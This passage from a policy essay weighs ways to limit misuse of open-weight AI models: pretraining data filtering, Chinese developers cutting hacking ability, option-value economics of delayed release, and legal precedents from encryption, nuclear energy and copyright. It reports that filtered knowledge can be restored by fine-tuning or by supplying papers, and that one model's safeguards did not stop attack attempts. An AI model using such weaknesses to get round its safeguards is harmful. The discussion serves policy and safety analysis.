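O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small, handled only text, and were weaker than other open models of the same size. They also note that a multiple-choice test measures factual knowledge, and making a weapon takes much more than that. They expect that better attacks than theirs exist, and they consider 10,000 steps a modest number, since someone who can run a hundred can easily run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good hazardous text. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, which were only a harmless substitute for hazardous material.

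The filter also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models, with each one, the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Models were worse at using the abstracts when the team both filtered the training data and suppressed the knowledge after training, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the team tried.

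A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge when a user supplies it, which is a weakness for safety but helps legitimate users. The WMDP-Bio benchmark includes questions about viral vectors, which gene therapists use to carry genes into cells, so a filtered model is less useful to them. They can recover some of what was lost by attaching the papers they are working from. A terrorist can do the same, but only after finding the right papers, and someone who can find them needs the model less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could also connect it to a database of the missing knowledge for trusted users only.

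### Experiments in 2026

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to make knowledge filtered out of a model's training data harder to restore. They removed medical papers, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and adjusted the weights at intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with a model trained on all the data, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained only on filtered data. The method somewhat reduced performance on other text, but the trade-off became more favourable in larger models. The largest open models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as this one, so the trend would have to continue far beyond this size to apply to them.

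Filtering did much worse in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of prose, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. In the models studied, filtering could be reversed with relatively few resources, possibly because the sequences all came from public sources. O'Brien and colleagues were relying on hazardous text being hard to assemble, and that protection disappears if an attacker can download the missing data.

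Filtering also seems to work better on broad subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes from the studies so far that removing an entire field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, while removing a niche topic does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A developer that wants to remove a few dangerous virology techniques may therefore have to remove much harmless virology too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which could keep the harmless parts of a paper.

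### Biology and cybersecurity

Someone who uses a model to translate contracts doesn't need it to know how a virus becomes airborne. O'Brien and colleagues say their filtering worked because such facts are precise and appear in a small part of the literature. They suspect that filtering works badly for general tendencies, such as producing abuse or complying with harmful requests, because a model needs no special facts for those.

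Hacking takes some specialist knowledge, but much of it is skill at reading code and noticing where it fails, which programmers also need to fix bugs. A filter that removed this skill could make the models worse at programming, one of their most common uses. Hacking ability can also appear without developers aiming for it. Z.AI said that GLM-5.3's hacking skills advanced faster than it expected in the last phase of training, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

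Attackers and defenders also do many of the same things. A security team that finds a flaw often writes a working attack to prove the flaw is real and check that the repair works. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work.

Someone who uses a model to help with a pathogen still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, whereas a model that is good at hacking can carry out much of an attack itself.

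### The Chinese releases of late 2026

Chinese companies tried to reduce their models' hacking ability anyway. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. In October, the government had proposed an export ban on AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. That same month, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

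The table includes Z.AI's earlier release for comparison.

| Model | What the developer did | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI, August) | Reviewed its security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems | Published two weeks after launch |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, October) | Removed hacking material from some of the training | Promised by 4 November |
| Hy4 (Tencent, November) | Filtered out material on offensive hacking | Promised within days of launch |
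| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba, November) | Added security measures | Withheld; smaller versions to follow |

Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the reductions scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can usually try again. If the failures were random, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time. Some tasks are probably beyond the model, so the real figure would be lower, but this is still a modest reduction. Kimi K3.1 Pro also did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

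Moonshot's stated aim was also modest, which was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model as good at hacking as the best one already available could still meet that standard.

The reduction may also not last as well as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which filtered the data from the start. Moonshot removed hacking material from the middle phase of training and from the practice tasks in the last phase, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it still contains whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking in the first phase of training. Attackers could also use Kimi K3 itself, whose weights are already public.

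Tencent filtered material on developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering and penetration testing out of the training data for its model Hy4, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Defenders do the last two every day. Antivirus researchers reverse-engineer malicious programs to learn what they do, and companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems before a criminal does. Tencent described the material it kept as "defensive", but a security team might find Hy4 less useful than an unfiltered model.

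Hy4 still competes well at other work. Tencent reports that in a blind test, 213 finance professionals gave it the highest average score of four open models on 579 tasks. The margin over a DeepSeek model was small, 3.04 to 2.97, and Tencent ran the test with its own financial technology division. Without results for an unfiltered Hy4, we can't tell whether the filtering reduced its performance.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but could not eliminate the risk.

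### Checking the companies' claims

AsiaOne reported that no outsider had verified Moonshot's figures when the company announced them in October. The closest official evidence comes from testing of Kimi K3 before the reductions. In July the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, ran the model on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. They published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

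Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, TechInformed reports. But Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code in any of the 41 tasks, which involved flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest models in the comparison did so in 20 of the 41 on average. The agencies also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Moonshot's test is probably much easier than ExploitBench, so a score of 81% on it doesn't show how Kimi K3.1 Pro would do against a well-defended program. The two agencies could find out by running ExploitBench on the new model. To measure how much the filtering achieved, they would also need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot would have to lend them.

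### Keeping back the largest model

Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and costs $1.50 per million input tokens. She contrasts its closed weights with earlier Qwen flagships, though Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba said it would publish smaller versions soon.

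Bloomberg reported no reason for the decision. Alibaba may have worried about misuse, but it also earns more if customers can't get the model from anyone else, and the model's 2.4 trillion parameters put it above the licensing threshold in China's draft rules. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Alibaba considered the model too dangerous to publish.

Most users lose little when a developer withholds only its largest model, but a smaller model may also serve an attacker nearly as well. GLM-5.3 has fewer than two trillion parameters, yet the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it the best at hacking among the open models it evaluated. EconoTimes reports that in Anthropic's runs of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 completed the attack in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, did so in 56. Because size is a poor guide to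 what a model can do, a developer that wants to hold back the dangerous models has to test each one.

### Waiting before release

A delay leaves the model intact. Any Z.AI customers who needed the weights lost two weeks of use, or about 4% of a year's value, and then got the full model. The benefit depends on what people do during the delay. If a company repairs a flaw in those two weeks, attackers can't use it, but any remaining flaws are as exposed as they would have been without the delay.

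Two weeks is short compared with the head start closed models already give defenders. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws. Volunteers who maintain free software may not have that access, so a warning from the developer is more useful to them.

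### How good a filter has to be

A filter can be worthwhile even if it stops less misuse than keeping the weights secret. In the earlier example, restricting the weights cost $10 billion a year and prevented half of a possible $1 trillion harm, so it broke even when the yearly probability of the harm was 2%. Suppose that a filter prevents only a quarter of the misuse but costs legitimate users just $200 million, because most of them don't notice it. These figures are again invented. With p as the yearly probability, the net benefits in billions of dollars are:

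Restricting the weights: 500p − 10

Filtering: 250p − 0.2

The filter breaks even at an annual probability of 0.08%, or once in 1,250 years. It remains the better choice until the probability reaches about 3.9%, where both options have a net benefit of $9.6 billion. Above that, the misuse that the filter lets through costs more than legitimate users would save. For hacking, the filter has less of an advantage if it harms programming and defensive work, or if attackers can easily undo it.

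### Why encryption had no equivalent

A developer can leave virology out of a language model because most users want the model for other things. Encryption had no comparable part to leave out, so a 40-bit key gave banks and smugglers the same weak protection. Weakened encryption also helped attackers read other people's data, as the FREAK attack showed. Leaving out virology makes a model less useful to virologists, but it doesn't expose anyone's data.

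Restricting cybersecurity capabilities is closer to restricting encryption. If every new open model were bad at finding flaws, the security teams that rely on them would find fewer, leaving more flaws in software that everyone uses. People who have never used an AI model would be less safe, much as the old export settings put voters in New South Wales at risk. Attackers would be weaker too, but only if they used the new models. A criminal can keep using an old copy of Kimi K3, while a company whose security policy rules out Chinese models, or whose data can't leave the premises, has fewer alternatives.

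## Restricting a technology before its legitimate uses spread

If a government had restricted open-weight models before the first release, criminals would have no old copies to fall back on, and no company would have built a product on such models. But the government would have known much less about what the models could do.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, people depend on the technology and change is slow and expensive. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) calls the two halves of this dilemma an early knowledge problem and a late power problem.

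Officials who restrict a technology early have to guess p and L in the inequality. If they wait, they can estimate both better, but N will have grown and e may have fallen because copies are already circulating.

Restricting a technology early sacrifices more than it seems to, because it also prevents uses that would have developed later. The people who would have benefited don't complain, because they don't know what they missed. By acting early, a government reliably saves only the cost of adjustment, such as rebuilding products and replacing equipment.

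To manage the dilemma, Collingridge recommended keeping technologies flexible, so that people could correct mistakes easily as evidence came in. A developer that publishes weights gives up much of that flexibility, so it is important to know when delaying publication does more good than harm.

### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the economics of such delays in 1974. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) presents a simple version using a tract of land. Land developed this year stays developed, but an owner who preserves it can still develop it next year, when more is known about the benefits. The option value of waiting is what the owner gains by being able to use that knowledge. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, ignored this value by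 replacing uncertain future benefits with their average.

The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose releasing the weights earns society b in each of two periods, but with probability q the model turns out to cause harm h in the second. Withholding the weights earns nothing, and money counts equally in both periods.

If the developer has to choose now or never, releasing is worth 2b − qh on average. Withholding is better if

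h > 2b/q

Now suppose the developer can wait one period and find out for certain whether the model is harmful. It gives up b in the first period. In the second, it releases the model if it is safe, which has probability 1 − q, and otherwise withholds it. Waiting is therefore worth (1 − q)b, which is more than 2b − qh if

h > b(1 + q)/q

If q is 0.1, the first threshold is 20b and the second is 11b. The table shows the average result for three sizes of harm when b is $10 billion.

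| Harm if the model is dangerous | Release now | Never release | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 0 | $9 billion |
| $150 billion | $5 billion | 0 | $9 billion |
| $250 billion | −$5 billion | 0 | $9 billion |

With a harm of $150 billion, a developer that considered only releasing now or never releasing would release the model and do $4 billion worse than by waiting. With a harm of $100 billion, it should release at once, even though it can't undo the release. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) reminded a critic that Arrow and Fisher had already said that irreversibility reduces the expected benefits of going ahead, but that those benefits can still exceed the costs.

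This argument doesn't require the developer to be especially cautious, because the calculation uses only averages, but it does require the release to be irreversible. If the developer could recall every copy as soon as it learned of the danger, releasing now would yield b in the first period and (1 − q)b on average in the second, which is always better than waiting.

Hosted access reduces what users lose by waiting. If it preserves 90% of the value of a release and does no harm itself, users lose only a tenth of b while they wait. Both thresholds then fall to a tenth of their former values, so waiting is the better choice if the harm exceeds $11 billion, rather than $110 billion.

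### When people learn only by using the technology

The example assumes that the developer learns the truth just by waiting. Fisher notes that postponing a decision gains nothing if no information arrives in the meantime, and the OECD says this kind of option value exists only when there is an opportunity to learn.

Suppose instead that the developer spends the first period testing the model. The tests detect a dangerous model with probability s and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the developer releases the model in the second period. Waiting now beats immediate release if

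h > b(1 + 1/(qs))

With q still at 0.1, perfect tests give the earlier threshold of 11b. Tests that catch 80% of dangerous models raise it to 13.5b, and tests that catch 60% raise it to 17.7b. If the tests catch less than about 53%, waiting is never the best choice, and the developer should release the model at once if the harm is below 20b and never release it if the harm is above that.

Fisher and Hanemann call learning "independent" when the information comes from a separate activity such as research, and "dependent" when it comes only from development itself. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting down the forest, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental uncertainty involved independent learning. They agreed that dependent learning strengthens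 the case for some development, but how much depends on how quickly the information arrives, and one exploratory well may be enough.

Language models involve both kinds of learning. Before anyone downloads a model, a laboratory can measure whether it turns known software flaws into working attacks, but not how many criminals will use it or how quickly companies will repair their systems in response. A hosted trial is something like an exploratory well, because the provider sees real use and can stop it. But it doesn't show what people would do once they could remove the safeguards.

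Waiting is also useless if nobody does suitable tests, and Paskov and colleagues found none for most of the open-weight models they reviewed.

### Two economic models of AI adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extended this reasoning from a single decision to an economy that gradually adopts a new technology. They found that society should adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

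In their model, each industry uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, after which every industry using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one is good news. If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, it falls at the rate

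λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the yearly chance of the disaster arriving if there is going to be one. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and set λ at 5%, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average. After 20 quiet years μ is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

The calculations assume that half of the affected industries can't switch back to the old technology. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, it takes about 40 years to reach every industry under the best policy. If it adds 1.8 points, it takes almost 60. But the faster-growing technology reaches its first industry sooner, after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one.

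Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capability and because the distant future becomes so valuable that a few years' delay matters little. This result depends on very large damages, which in the example are between one and five times the gross output of each industry a disaster affects. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal.

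In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, private companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they ignore harm to other people. A government could correct this with taxes or with what they call a regulatory sandbox, which keeps the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. A sandbox is easier to enforce on a hosted model than on published weights, because a regulator can forbid hospitals to use a downloaded model but can't confine the file to approved industries.

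The weakest assumption, at least for AI, is that society learns about the disaster at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning and that their conclusions should be treated with caution.

Gans (2025) changed this assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* and often got the opposite result. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts AI. Suppose full adoption earns $10 billion a period, with a 30% chance that AI also does $35 billion of damage a period. The expected damage is $10.5 billion a period, so a planner who could learn nothing would reject AI.

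A planner who can reverse course should adopt AI everywhere. This loses $0.5 billion on average in the first period, but the planner learns whether AI is safe. There is a 70% chance that it is, in which case it earns $10 billion in the second period. Otherwise, the planner abandons it. The expected total gain is $6.5 billion.

If adoption is irreversible, adopting AI everywhere loses $1 billion on average. The planner does best by starting with about 47% of the economy, for an expected gain of $1.1 billion. Starting at that level gives the planner a fair chance of discovering the harm while limiting the damage.

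Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for the earlier paper's assumption. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning anything, and a pessimist is one who wouldn't.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
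| In the laboratory | Unchanged | Slower for an optimist; unchanged for a pessimist |

Gans thinks laboratory tests work best for products, such as medicines, that behave the same way in the laboratory and in the world. They work less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. For example, a school might find that AI makes homework harder to assess long before it finds out whether students learn more with AI as a personal tutor.

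The two papers agree more than their headlines suggest, since both recommend that an optimist slow down if adoption is irreversible. This favours learning as much as possible from tests and hosted use before publishing weights. If only open use can reveal the harm, Gans's model gives a pessimist a reason to allow a limited release, but a developer can't easily limit the spread of a file that anyone may copy.

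### Academic cryptography before it had a market

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, on which secure web connections now depend. Few people outside governments worked on encryption then, and even six years later the field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). This was about as early in a technology's life as most restrictions could come.

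In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society that papers at its coming symposium might break the Arms Export Control Act. The society held the symposium anyway, though professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would support the presenters. The government took no action. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

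The government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions in 1978. George Davida, a Milwaukee professor who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, learned that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison for disclosing how it worked. The other order covered a cheap voice scrambler that three engineers in Seattle wanted to sell. An Army reviewer had advised against secrecy, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Inman chose to "err on the side of national security", according to an NSA history quoted by a reader of the blog post *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

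Both orders ended after protests and press coverage, Davida's after about two months and the engineers' after about six. The reader who quoted the NSA history worked out that the engineers had nearly lost their foreign patent rights, but thought the patent was worthless.

The NSA then tried to influence research through grants. In a 1980 letter, it told the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that publishing the probable results of two projects would seriously harm national security. The projects belonged to Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA method. The foundation funded both. Adleman had to report any results that might need to be secret and hold them back for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university objected to the wording, and his grant arrived about a year after the letter.

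A committee made up of academics and the NSA's lawyer proposed a milder system, in which researchers could choose to send their papers to the agency before publication. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. Davida, the committee's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA worried that a major breakthrough might be published anyway.

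These restrictions delayed identifiable work by between a few weeks and about a year. They did little harm, partly because the field was small and partly because researchers resisted. But the delays are weak evidence of how much harm a successful restriction would have done. The British case is better evidence. By 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption. GCHQ kept them secret until 1997, and no bank or shop used its work. The American versions were public, and within twenty years they were protecting purchases in web browsers.

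If the NSA had classified those ideas in 1976, the public might have lost years of secure online commerce, unless someone else had soon published them. Nobody could have included that loss in N, because online shops did not exist yet. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies to benefits as well as harms. Inman later thought he should have worried less. Sean (2015), in *An Early History of the Crypto Wars*, quotes him as saying he would have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

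Wallerstein doubted that voluntary review would work in other fields, because cryptography had few researchers, few troublesome papers and an agency that understood the subject. Open-weight AI may have such an agency, but it lacks the other two conditions, and people publish far too many models for a few specialists to read about, let alone test.

### Atomic energy

Congress restricted atomic energy even earlier in its development. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, gave the government ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it. Its secrecy rules covered the use of that material for power as well as weapons. The 1954 Act let companies own power reactors under licence and gave them access to some of the secret data, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

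The Acts still allowed some civilian uses. The day after President Truman signed the 1946 Act, the reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, sent its first shipment of radioactive isotopes to a cancer hospital. Officials could permit this because small amounts of a medical isotope are no help in making a bomb. Power reactors were harder to separate from weapons because they use fissile material and can produce plutonium.

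Comparing countries gives a rough idea of how much the 1946 Act delayed nuclear electricity. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, Britain opened a much larger plant in 1956, and the first full-scale American plant followed in December 1957. The American lag was short, but governments led all three projects, so the comparison can't show what private companies would have done with earlier access. The lost value was probably modest, because American utilities could generate electricity more cheaply from coal.

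The restrictions may have done harm beyond delay. Gans cites research by Bryan on how military requirements favored some reactor designs over others that might have made power more safely or efficiently. A government that controls a technology early can influence which version of it develops, and an estimate of years of delay doesn't include that effect.

### Equipment that spread before the restriction

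The opposite mistake is to restrict a technology only after it is widely used. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China give two examples in their report on Chinese AI models. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Drones from the Chinese company DJI similarly spread to farmers, surveyors, police forces and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025.

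These cases show that late restriction can be expensive, but that doesn't prove that an earlier one would have been cheaper. Suppose owners can remove a technology at cost c before it does any harm. In the two-period example, allowing it now earns b in the first period, and then either b or −c in the second. Waiting is better only if

c > b/q

If there is an even chance that equipment will turn out to be dangerous, restricting it early is worthwhile only if removing it later would cost more than twice what users gain from it in a period. Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment cost at least $5 billion. The chairmen's foreword doesn't compare this with what rural carriers and their customers saved on equipment in the meantime, so it doesn't show whether an earlier restriction would have been worthwhile.

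The chairmen write that the response to early warnings came too late, so ignorance was also not the main problem. Once officials have the information they were waiting for, further delay has no option value and only raises the cost of replacing the technology.

The chairmen argue that models will be harder to remove than network equipment, because people can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. This concern is fair for fine-tuned models inside complicated products, which can take months to replace, but weaker for a company that uses a model through a service such as OpenRouter and can switch to another fairly easily. Congress could also find the rural carriers that used the equipment and pay them to cooperate, but a criminal with a downloaded model won't come forward for compensation.

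### Each new capability

The early stage is over for models that are already public. A government that restricted them now would disrupt legitimate uses that have already spread, without retrieving the copies. A more capable model may start a new early stage, because nobody depends on its new abilities yet and a short delay would do users little harm.

The period before legitimate uses spread is much shorter for model weights than it was for encryption in the 1970s. Hosting companies, programming tools and customers are already in place when a new model comes out, so people can come to rely on it within weeks. Competitors also catch up quickly. The House committees point out that Z.AI's newest open-weight model came close to Claude Mythos Preview at hacking only five months after Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release.

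Waiting is less valuable if a competitor may publish a similar model anyway. Suppose a competitor has a 50% chance of doing so in the second period, whatever the tests find. In the earlier example with perfect tests, waiting would then be better than immediate release only if the harm exceeded 21b, rather than 11b. Less delay would therefore be justified if only the United States restricted its developers than if China did too.

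Option value supports delaying release until a set date if most users have hosted access in the meantime and someone runs tests that could change the decision. Without any testing, it doesn't support a delay. If a harm would appear only when people had the weights, the developer could publish a smaller version first and watch how people used it. This would reveal more about that harm than a hosted trial would, but the developer could never take the smaller version back.

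## How courts and statutes treat tools with many lawful uses

A government needs legal authority to delay or forbid the release of a model, and some laws treat a tool differently if it has many lawful uses. No American court appears to have ruled on a ban on publishing model weights. The closest decisions concern video recorders, encryption code, a program for decrypting DVDs and two Chinese apps.

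### The video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony because people used its Betamax recorder to copy the studios' films and programmes. In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony. Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, so the studios had to argue that a company is liable for selling a machine if it should know that some buyers will misuse it.

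The Court found no precedent for this in copyright law and borrowed a rule from patent law. A seller can be liable for patent infringement for supplying a part made specially for a patented machine, but not for supplying a "staple article" with substantial lawful uses. Otherwise the patent holder could control the sale of an ordinary product that the patent doesn't cover. By analogy, the maker of a copying machine isn't liable if the machine is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

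The judges didn't say how much lawful use is enough, because one use, recording a broadcast at home to watch later, settled the case. The two studios owned well under 10% of what was on television, and some owners of other programmes were happy for people to tape them. Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day, testified that he had no objection to home taping.

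A general-purpose model would easily pass this test. Its developer would need to show only one substantial lawful use, such as translation, and the share of users who misuse the model wouldn't matter.

A company's conduct also affects whether it is liable. In 2005 the Supreme Court held Grokster liable for its users' copying because the company had encouraged infringement, even though its file-sharing program could handle any kind of file. In March 2026 the Court overturned a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated reports that they were downloading music illegally. A company is now liable for contributory infringement only if it encourages infringement or tailors its service to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The ruling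 also makes it harder to sue AI companies over what their users copy.

These decisions determine when a company must pay for its customers' copyright infringement. They don't prevent the government from licensing a product to protect the public, and Congress can change the rule even for copyright. In 1998 it banned tools designed mainly to break copy protection, even if they have some lawful uses.

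### Hidden microphones

A 1968 law on eavesdropping equipment sets a stricter test for sellers. Under section 2512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person can go to prison for up to five years for making, selling or possessing a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The person must know or have reason to know this, and the device must have some connection with the mail or with interstate or foreign commerce.

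The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* lists some of the devices Congress had in mind, including microphones disguised as a wristwatch, a fountain pen or the olive in a martini. The Senate report on the bill exempted broadcasters' directional microphones, although they can also pick up distant conversations.

Suppose a device's design makes it suitable mostly for bugging, but 30% of its buyers use it lawfully. The seller would probably be safe under a test like the one in *Sony*, because 30% is substantial, but could go to prison under section 2512, because the main use is illegal.

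Section 2512 doesn't cover AI models, but Congress could copy its wording. A ban on weights that are "primarily useful" for crime would cover a model trained only to write malicious code. It wouldn't cover Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, and it probably wouldn't cover a copy of either with its safeguards removed, since it would still translate contracts and fix bugs as well as before. Such copies are a large part of why officials worry about open weights, so a ban with this wording would prevent little misuse, though it would also do little harm to legitimate users.

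The advertising rule in section 2512 is broader because it bans advertising that promotes a device for secret interception, even if the device is mainly useful for something else. A similar rule for AI would let people share a general model but not promote it as a hacking tool. That might stop some sellers who look for customers in public, but it wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence agency from downloading the model.

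### Export and sanctions law

Under American export regulations, technology and software are "published" if the public can get them without restrictions on passing them on. Posting a file on a public website is enough, and the regulations then no longer apply to it. The August 2026 text of *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, makes exceptions for some encryption software and for ready-to-print gun files.

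To require a licence for publishing weights, officials would have to add a third exception to the exclusion, which they could do without Congress because the exclusion is a regulation. Some open-weight models may already not qualify as published. If a model's licence forbids users to redistribute the weights, the government could argue that the developer has restricted their further dissemination, even if many people have downloaded them.

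The exclusion is less helpful to companies that offer hosted access, because a model's answer to one user isn't available to the public. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of models from four leading American developers. The testers asked plain questions and didn't try to get around safeguards. In at least one category of weapon, every model gave information that arms-export rules would probably cover, though nobody built anything to check its accuracy.

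Just Security argues that the company running the model is probably the exporter in such a case, though how export law applies to hosted models is disputed more generally. The controls extend from aerospace to advanced manufacturing, so a filter that blocked everything they might cover would severely limit the model's usefulness for research and teaching. Just Security recommends strict standards for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest.

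The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has a special process for finding and controlling "emerging and foundational" technologies. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, officials must invite public comment and take three things into account:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- how controls might affect its development in the United States;
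- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

The first and third factors are mostly about e in the inequality. The second covers only part of the cost, because it counts harm to American developers but not to people who only use the technology. A separate statement of policy in the Act is broader and calls for full consideration of the effect on the American economy.

Cremean weighs AI under the three factors and concludes that controls on AI software would have limited effect and should be narrow. But officials only have to consider the factors, and they can add items to the control list under other powers in the Act. The Act also exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary procedure for challenging a regulation in court. A company that thought officials had ignored millions of lawful users would therefore struggle to get a judge to consider its complaint unless it could make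 a constitutional argument.

Sanctions law protects information more firmly. Presidents impose most sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Congress amended the act in 1988 and 1994 to stop presidents from using it to block trade in "informational materials" in any format, such as books, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, because the app carried users' videos.

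It is unsettled whether a weights file counts as informational material. The 2018 Act also applies the exemption to ordinary export controls, but the exemption does not cover exports that the government controlled for national security under an older statute. Congress has since replaced most of that statute, so it is unclear how far this exclusion extends.

The table applies the three provisions to three possible restrictions.

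| Provision | Licence to send closed weights abroad | Licence to publish weights | Ban on using Chinese weights in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion for published technology | No change needed | Officials must add an exception | Doesn't apply |
| Three factors in the 2018 Act | Officials must consider them if they use the special process | Officials must consider them if they use the special process | Don't apply |
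| Exemption for informational materials | Probably a weak obstacle | Unsettled | Possibly a serious obstacle under emergency powers, but none if Congress passes a new law |

### Encryption code and free speech

Congress can amend any of these statutes, but not the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Two academics used it in the 1990s to challenge the controls on encryption.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. A district judge in California held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion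 over who could publish it.

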